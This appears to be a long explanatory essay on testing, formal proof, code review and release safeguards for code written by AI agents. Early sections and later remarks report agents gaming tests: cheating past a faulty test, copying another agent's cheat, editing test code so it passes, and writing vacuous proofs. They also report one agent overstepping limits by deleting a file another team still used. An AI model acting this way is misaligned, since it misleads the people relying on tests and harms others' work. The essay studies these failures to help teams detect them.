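Whether tests still work when an AI agent writes the code depends heavily on the model, the task and the instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the test as faulty.

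Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Many real projects tell agents something similar. Seeing another agent's cheat succeed had an even larger effect, with 94% of agents cheating after they saw one in a shared record of accepted work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat.

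In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often agents cheated for 20 models, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs.

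These rates measure cheating across several kinds of ordinary agent work, so they are not the share of code that agents have shaped to fit tests. Cheating here includes overstepping limits as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even so, the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for these uncertainties to explain.

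A low cheating rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Researchers may also miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its counts of cheating in cybersecurity tests as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the agents' logs can miss cases.

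The spread in cheating rates between models suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, which is good news for a team choosing an agent. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a team that runs thousands of tasks will still encounter some cheating, and it can't identify those cases from passing tests.

### Keeping the tests independent

The simplest remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. The memorised compiler failed as soon as the researchers ran tests it had not been built around. Hidden tests are less useful for detecting whether an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back up to 30% of the test cases for a set of programming problems and let agents see and edit the rest. The hidden tests added little to detection, while an AI judge that examined the agents' work did very well in clear cases.

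Hidden tests also become less effective with repeated use. Each time a team tells the agent which hidden test failed, the agent learns something about that test, and after enough rounds it can fit the code to the hidden tests too. Sion and April propose keeping the test secret and giving the agent only an example of the wrong behaviour and the requirement it breaks.

Hidden tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. In METR's study, maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

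A second remedy is to have a different person or agent write tests from the specification before seeing the code. Sion and April tested this approach with AI agents on three small web services. One agent built each service and wrote its own tests. A second agent, running the same model but without access to the first agent's conversation, wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services. On average, the first agent's tests caught 85.1% of them and the second agent's caught 95.4%.

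The improvement came from a few faults, since the two did equally well on 34 of the 46. The builder's programs were correct every time, so it had not misread the specification or fit its code to the visible tests. But it never tested some subtle cases that its code handled properly, so a later change could have broken them unnoticed. Using a model from a different company as the second agent brought no improvement over the builder's own tests, though one pair of models is too few to show whether variety helps.

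Another advantage of the second agent was that it raised questions about the specification. For instance, it asked how the service should treat upper and lower case in foreign alphabets, which the researchers had deliberately left open and the builder never asked about.

Independent tests can also be wrong. In the same experiment, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, partly because the researchers' software could not run some of the tests properly. With that fixed, they would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, although under 1% of the second agent's tests were wrong. A small error rate matters when a single failure blocks a release. If 0.7% of tests are wrong, a set of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test (1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 50%).

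Agents make more of these mistakes on harder material. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents on building checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. When the researchers supplied inputs proven to expose the violations that the agents had missed, most were still missed, so the main problem was judging the output. A person should therefore review disputed tests before anyone changes the code to satisfy them.

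The third remedy is to randomize the inputs on every run, which makes memorising them pointless. Hoare had the same aim for human programmers when he advised choosing tests at random at the last minute, and he wanted a computer to generate the tests directly from the specification where possible. Suppose a team has prepared 1,000 tests and the program would fail 100 of them. If the team runs 100 chosen at random, the chance that the program passes them all is below one in 30,000.

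This works only if the agent can't alter the rule for judging the results. Ng's teams have caught an agent changing test code to make the tests easier to pass, and random inputs don't prevent that. The inputs also have to vary in the right ways. Luu found that fuzzers written by agents turned up real and often serious bugs within minutes on most projects, yet left out basic cases that a hasty human would have included. He could get good fuzzers by giving the agents detailed directions, but he has not managed to build a system in which agents keep improving their own tests without help from a person or from failures and complaints after release.

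## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. The specification is written in logic, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from what came before.

### A proof about sorting

Suppose a function sorts a list of numbers. It sets the first number aside, sorts the others in the same way, and then inserts the number it set aside just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Its author writes this specification:

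*for any two positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]*

The proof starts with an empty list, which is already in order. It then shows that if the function correctly sorts every list of *n* numbers, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1. Given the longer list, the function sets one number aside and, by assumption, sorts the other *n* correctly. It then inserts the number it set aside so that everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, which leaves the whole list in order. The function therefore works for one number because it works for none, for two because it works for one, and so on for lists of any length.

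Unfortunately, a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof of that. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. It isn't enough to add that the lists must be equally long and that every input number must appear in the output, since a function could then turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2]. The missing line is:

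*every number appears as many times in the output as in the input*

The original function also meets this requirement, because it never drops or duplicates a number. A single test that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] would have exposed the function that returns nothing.

People use two kinds of tool for proofs about software. With proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, someone writes out the proof and a small core program checks it. With Dafny, or with Verus for the Rust language, the programmer adds hints to the code and an automated solver tries to complete the proof.

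### Why so few programs have proofs

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all other programs may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says it has 8,700 lines of C. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a machine checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre that ran the project, attribute 12 person-years to the kernel proof and 10 to the tools and theory it needed. Writing the first version of the C code took two weeks.

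The team estimated that verifying a similar kernel again would take 6 person-years, but the work would still require rare skills. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Like Cook, he thinks proof has cost more than it was worth for most software, and he adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

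De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought program proofs would fail because they wouldn't get the scrutiny that mathematical proofs do. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, rework it and use the result elsewhere. Without that scrutiny, errors survive. Even with it, a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years. Program proofs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, so people must accept them on blind faith or not at all. They also saw no reason why a proof should still hold after a programmer had changed even one line of the program.

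Proof checkers have resolved much of this. Nobody needs to read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, because a machine checks them more reliably than any reader could. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported keeping the proof current for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. Computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in a note on his 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, that the paper he was replying to made excellent observations but contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

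One of those observations has held up very well. Someone has to turn people's informal idea of what they need into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step.

### What proof bought

By NICTA's count, the seL4 team found 16 bugs through testing and about 460 through verification, of which 160 were in the C code. If all 16 were also in the C code, testing had found only 9% of the known defects there (16 of 176). This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because the team spent only two months on debugging and testing, and some of the 160 bugs might never have caused a failure. The other 300 or so bugs were split evenly between the design and the specification. Attempting a proof can expose mistakes in a specification because correct code often can't be proved to meet an incorrect specification.

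Compilers offer a fairer comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and silently produced wrong code on some valid input.

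That included CompCert, but its wrong-code errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. It had none of the middle-stage bugs that the researchers had found in every other compiler. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), on the blog of Richard Lipton, one of the 1979 critics, quotes this result. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than its main rivals, so less can go wrong, but the result is still about the best evidence that proof removes defects that ordinary engineering leaves behind.

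### What AI changes

Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. It hardly matters that language models often produce confident nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent tries again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer the proved code to code written by a human.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models usually had five attempts at each task, and their success depended heavily on the language.

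| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny's solver does much of the proving itself. Verus also uses a solver, but programmers must handle details such as numbers too large for the machine to store. Most of these tasks need under 100 lines of code.

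Models have since become much better at this. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the statements to be proved in Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single proof of this kind can take an expert days. The agent could try up to thirty times per statement, guided by the checker's error messages. It proved all 4,257 statements in the library's four core parts and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had managed between 12% and 48% on mostly easier material. But experts had already divided the work into provable statements, and the model may have seen their published proofs in training.

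Building a whole verified program is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write both code and Lean proofs for 43 projects based on real software. With 90 minutes for each project, GPT-5.5 met 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. The unfinished work tended to involve properties of the whole project, which agents could prove only after proving a shared set of smaller results. Results would probably improve with longer runs and the stronger models released since.

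### Proving the wrong thing

A high rate of accepted proofs can provide very little evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using an existing method, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had confirmed, for instance, that the code would eventually stop, but not that it gave the right answer. The examples in the prompt also lacked such statements, so the finding is more a warning about using acceptance rates as a measure than about the model.

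The researchers' own system required each proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.8% failed on another. The researchers give an example of a specification that is too weak. A function is meant to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so a function that always returns 0 passes verification.

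In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good specification helps a coding agent. They wrote formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the problems. Unaided, it passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which the agent's patch failed and the human fix worked. Counting those patches as failures lowered the success rate to 58.2%.

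When the agent received a correct specification, it passed the tests on about 95% of problems, and nearly all of those patches also passed formal verification. Less than half of the gain came from learning which functions to change. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than when it worked unaided. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour, like the sorting specification.

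The 95% figure is optimistic for real projects because whoever wrote the specifications could consult the human fix and the hidden tests, neither of which a team has when it starts a new feature.

Kleppmann acknowledged that the difficulty would shift to the specification, but he thought AI could help translate between English and logic at a manageable risk. The results from Ma and colleagues suggest that the risk is larger than he hoped, at least with that model. Proofs are a good task for AI because a checker can reject every invalid one. Better models will presumably write better specifications, but the checker still can't detect when a specification leaves out something the customer wanted.

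Letting one agent write both the specification and the code is also risky. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that proving the two agree is valuable only if people derived them independently. An agent that misread the bank's late-fee rule could put the same mistake in both and prove that they match, just as it could write a test that agrees with its faulty code.

### What a proof takes for granted

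Proofs also rest on assumptions about whatever they don't cover. Trustworthy Systems lists seL4's assembly code and 1,200 lines of its C startup code as unverified. Ma and colleagues proved properties of only new or changed code, and assumed that the existing functions it called behaved as described. Their tools could not verify the repository's Python directly, so they verified a translation of each patch and assumed that it matched the original. Extensive tests supported both assumptions, but neither was proved.

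Some requirements are missing from the specification. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification because none of them covered speed.

The 1979 critics feared that confidence in proofs would lead engineers to remove other protections. They called this the Titanic effect and quoted the designers of one language, who had made no special provision for handling runtime errors because they expected every program to be verified. Such protections are part of the over-engineering that Hoare credited with keeping imperfect software running.

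### Testing the specification

A proof can't show that the specification is right, so teams have to test the specification too. They can check whether it accepts known good outputs and rejects known bad ones. Ma and colleagues also confirmed that each original, faulty program failed to verify, then used mutation testing to see whether small defects in the corrected version would break the proof. For example, if a sorting function that drops a number still verifies, the specification is missing a requirement.

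Amazon combines proof and testing in Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers every input to the model, and the tests can reveal where the production code behaves differently from the model.

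In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) wrote that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof up in opposition to testing. He expected engineers would always reach a point where specifying more takes more effort than it is worth, and would test the rest. AI reduces the effort of proving much more than the effort of deciding what to prove. For the bank, "no fee up to and including the third day" can be written in one line of logic, but "customers can understand their statements" has no obvious formal version.

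## What does code review catch, and can it keep pace with AI agents?

A person who reads a change can judge things that tests and proofs don't cover, such as whether customers will understand their statements or whether the next programmer will understand the code. But reading is slow, and agents have greatly increased the amount of code to read.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review started out as a formal meeting. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM ran it, with about four people in set roles: the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Everyone studies the material beforehand, using checklists and a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, one person, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud, covering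 every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. When they find an error, the moderator notes it and the group moves on without trying to solve it. The coder makes the corrections later and the moderator checks them. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan planned for 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the inspection meeting. He limited meetings to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that. At those speeds, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines (4 × (1,000 ÷ 125 + 1,000 ÷ 150)) before correcting any errors. He argued that inspection is still worthwhile because correcting an error late costs 10 to 100 times as much as correcting it early.

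In his best-documented example, two programmers at the insurance company Aetna wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found another 8 per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so inspection accounted for 82% of the known errors (38 of 46). Most of the logic errors the inspections found were omissions, which mutation testing can't reveal. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, compared with the company's usual estimate of 62.

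One small program is weak evidence, and IBM used such figures to illustrate what inspection could achieve. Aetna's inspectors also covered more than 500 statements an hour, several times Fagan's pace for systems software, so slow reading may matter less when the program is simple.

Few teams hold these meetings now. Instead, one or two colleagues read each pull request when they have time and approve it or ask for changes. Nobody paraphrases the code aloud, and an approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read every line.

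### What reviewers find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, kept team members aware of each other's work, and produced alternative solutions.

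Siy and Votta estimated that 75% of the defects found in code reviews affect maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code later. On that estimate, only about one in four would be a mistake that makes the program do the wrong thing, like the bank's late-fee error.

Review is probably worth more than a low count of such mistakes suggests. Code that people understand is easier to change without breaking it, and a colleague who has read it can repair it when its author is away. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which greater participation in review was associated with fewer defects after release. Careful teams probably take more precautions of every kind, though, so review may not account for the whole difference.

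### Reading speed

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed records of two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from Humphrey's training course, in which developers review their own programs. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after accounting for their ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects and design reviews found nearly two thirds.

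Even at a good pace, a reader may miss almost half the defects. A colleague might find more defects than these developers did, because a fresh reader doesn't share the author's assumptions, or might find fewer, because the colleague knows less about what the code should do.

A company that sells review tools gave similar advice based on its own data, which CMCrossroads published. It suggested reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at a rate below 500 lines an hour. The company measured defects found per line, so some fast reviewers may have found fewer defects because the code they read had fewer. Kemerer and Paulk's measure is better because it compares the defects a review removed with the defects present.

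### A company that doubled its output

The most complete record of how AI agents affect code review comes from a business software company with several hundred engineers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis.

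The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the average number per reviewer roughly doubled.

The changes also got longer. In early 2025, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month, which would take one careful reader about 26 hours at 200 lines an hour. By April 2026, this had more than doubled to 12,505 lines, or about 63 hours of reading, though some of those lines were deletions or machine-generated files that need less attention.

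| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages do not account for the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, the company later had about 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39. Human reviewers did more work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed also rose, from about 11 to 99.

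The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Hurried reading seems a more likely explanation than careful reading of good code when a reviewer's load doubles and nearly all the extra reviews have no comments.

Waiting times also rose. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Average waits across all changes eventually fell because the company merged more of them without human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically.

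The company was a favourable place to try AI because it had unlimited budgets for the tools and many new codebases. Developers gained much less in its older code, so organisations with mostly old code may see less pressure on their reviewers.

### Why reverts didn't rise

He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They estimate that each developer's reverts rose about 1.4 times with AI, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, one would expect reverts to make up a larger share.

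They also looked for quick repairs. In the week after an AI-labelled change merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. The increase in activity was therefore general, and not noticeably larger for fixes than for features.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Many serious defects would have caused visible problems within days, and engineers would have reverted or fixed the changes responsible. They don't rule out slower damage, because a change gets reverted only if someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. In Adams's data from IBM, about 91% of defects would each take a given user at least 158 years to encounter. Such defects could build up for a long time without affecting the revert rate.

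Code can also become harder to understand without failing, which slows later changes and introduces new mistakes into them. The study did not measure maintainability and had no records of defects or incidents.

The revert rate has other weaknesses. Developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes, which rarely need reverting. Many trivial additions would also lower the overall revert rate, even if risky changes had got worse. And users are exposed to the number of bad changes, which grew, rather than to their share. Ten months of steady revert rates would look much the same whether or not slow damage occurred, and none of this is evidence that it did.

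### Reviewers in open-source projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for similar strain in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Their data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter.

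The share of changes that people reviewed was steadier than at He's company. It stayed near 80% for changes without detectable AI use. For changes with detectable use, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. The clear exception was 42 accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more pull requests in a quarter. The share of their changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to around 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

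By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. The second group surely includes some AI-written code, because the researchers could detect AI only where it left a trace.

Much of this drop may come from the growth in code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before while giving each line much less attention.

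In a different sample of public projects, human review of agents' work increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. Perhaps many early users were only experimenting, and projects became stricter once agents did more of the real work.

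Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better, because a developer who gave the agent mistaken instructions would probably approve code that follows them.

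### How many defects do AI reviewers find?

At He's company, AI took over much of the code review that people had stopped doing. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives the best recent evidence on how well AI can review code. It contains 1,000 real pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that was later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before merging and missed the rest, which were found later. An AI agent reviews each change without being told that it contains a bug, and passes if one of its top five comments identifies the bug.

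The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, including 79.6% of those that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes on average. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need almost an hour for the median change of 189 lines.

AI found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed, which is impressive, but the test probably overstates its ability somewhat. The researchers kept only bugs with clear descriptions that they could trace to a particular change, and some models might have seen the later fixes during training. On 800 further tasks from two private company codebases, which the models could not have trained on, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the company bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1%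 of the open-source bugs, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The other bugs required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running the code.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the test's design, because half the bugs the researchers put in it were ones that people had already caught. The 82.1% adds the agent's success on the other half (50% + 0.5 × 64.2%), so neither number measures how well people review. The 82.1% is also right only if people would read just as carefully with an AI review in front of them. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time.

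In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best systems they tested caught only about a third of 174 known defects in open-source Python projects. This rate is lower than in the first benchmark, mostly because they tested older or smaller models, and only on defects that had escaped human review. GPT-5-mini, which both studies tested, found 33.7% of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in the first benchmark.

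### False alarms

It is much harder to tell how often AI reviewers flag sound code. Neither benchmark gives a false-alarm rate, because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may still point to a real one. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and roughly one in eight comments matched the known bug. The rest could be anything from reports of serious problems to noise.

Pereira and colleagues had AI judges decide whether each comment was useful, which is the nearest available substitute. The judges rated 78.0% of comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by whether its comments seemed sensible would have greatly overestimated how many defects it catches.

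In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested false alarms more directly. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version of the code, and asked whether the code met its requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that the code is faulty. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so current ones may do better. Jin and Chen suggest running tests on both the original code and the proposed fix before accepting the model's verdict.

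When most changes are sound, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a reviewer's warnings wrong. Suppose one change in ten has a defect, and an AI reviewer flags 70% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 changes, it flags 7 that are defective and 18 that are sound, so 72% of its warnings are wrong. Engineers will soon want to override the reviewer if it can block merges, and they may stop reading its comments if it can't.

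### Does a model overlook defects in its own code?

An AI reviewer adds less if it misses the same defects as the agent that wrote the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with two models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer read it and submitted a final version without running any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

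| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The results on individual problems suggest that Claude can catch some of its own mistakes, even though reviewing its own code produced no net gain. Claude's first drafts failed on 10 problems. Its own review repaired 3 of them but broke 3 programs that had worked. GPT-5.5, the outside reviewer, also repaired 3 of the 10 but broke 13 working programs.

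GPT-5.5's drafts failed on 33 problems. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of them itself, while Claude repaired 26. Claude was also the stronger programmer, which may explain some of the difference. Reviewers in this experiment could rewrite the whole solution, so some repairs may have come from solving the problem again rather than finding a defect.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more evidence of separate blind spots. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from variety. Song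 could not verify many of the same-model records, and the errors were planted rather than the model's own.

Song also tested whether the reviewer does better in a new session, where it can't see the conversation in which the model wrote the work. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Sion and April saw a larger benefit from separating the agents, but their agents wrote and ran tests, which may depend less on noticing a mistake by reading.

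On this evidence, a model can find many of its own mistakes, and a weaker reviewer from another company may be worse than no reviewer if it can rewrite the code. A team choosing a second model should first test how many known defects it finds and how much sound code it rejects, rather than choose it because it comes from a different developer.

### Should some changes merge without human review?

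At He's company, about half of all changes got a human approval without a written comment. If the reviewer didn't understand the change, the approval was a very weak check. Bodkin and colleagues want more human oversight of AI-written code, but they also call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Dropping such approvals for low-risk changes would give reviewers more time for the rest. A reviewer with 20 hours a month for 6,000 lines has to read 300 lines an hour. If a third of those lines could merge without human review, the reviewer could slow down to 200 lines an hour.

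Good AI reviewers strengthen this argument because they find many of the bugs people miss. Centaur also kept its processors reliable with little routine review, although it had far better tests than most software companies.

The main technical objection to AI reviewers is that they do worst where a mistake is hard to see. Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers succeeded less often on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs that required knowledge of code elsewhere. The reviewers sometimes relied on misleading descriptions or comments, which is a serious weakness when the agent that wrote the change also wrote its description.

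Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use AI to assist human reviewers, not to decide what merges. They based this advice on systems that found a third of known defects. The newer results weaken the case for it on open-source code, but it remains strong for large private codebases, where AI reviewers still do considerably worse.

Even if AI reviewers found every defect, people who stopped reading the code might gradually lose the ability to repair it, or to tell when an agent has misunderstood what they want. Bacchelli and Bird's results suggest that developers learn a codebase partly by reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues found this worry in the blog posts and forum threads they analysed, alongside claims that AI can take over review entirely. They theorise that the effect of AI depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

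Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring that understanding directly, at least in companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without using AI. If they couldn't, the company would pause releases that depended on that work until they could. If a quarter of the company's work would fail such an audit, audits of 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). No company has tried this yet, and it would take scarce experts away from other work.

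It seems reasonable to let selected changes merge without human review, but choosing them by size alone would be a mistake, because the bank's late-fee error was in a single line. Bug fixes are also risky to merge this way. After allowing for size and other differences, Yang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix. Better candidates are changes that would do little harm if wrong and are easy to undo, such as a correction to the wording of a help page. A person should check any change to how the bank calculates charges against the specification.

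He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A team could test its choice by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes that skipped review. If 2% of those changes contained a defect that a careful reader would notice, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^150). This check would not find defects that careful readers also miss, which could be almost half of all defects on Kemerer and Paulk's figures.

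## How do release safeguards limit the damage from defects that get through?

Some defects get past both tests and reviewers, so teams release software in ways that limit the harm a missed defect can do. These safeguards work well when a defect causes visible trouble within days, but much less well when the trouble takes months to appear. An AI agent that changes a live system directly bypasses most of them.

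### The late-fee change goes live

The bank's change still contains the mistake about the third day when a reviewer approves it and the programmer merges it. An automated system then builds the source code into the package that the bank's servers will run, and runs the full set of tests on it. This catches changes that worked separately but clash, for instance because another programmer had that same morning renamed the function that looks up due dates. It doesn't catch the late-fee mistake, which no test covers.

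The next safeguard is the staged rollout. Suppose the bank has a million customers, and one in 500 pays exactly three days late in a given month. Releasing the change to everyone would cause 2,000 wrong fees a month, compared with 20 if the bank releases it to 1% of customers first.

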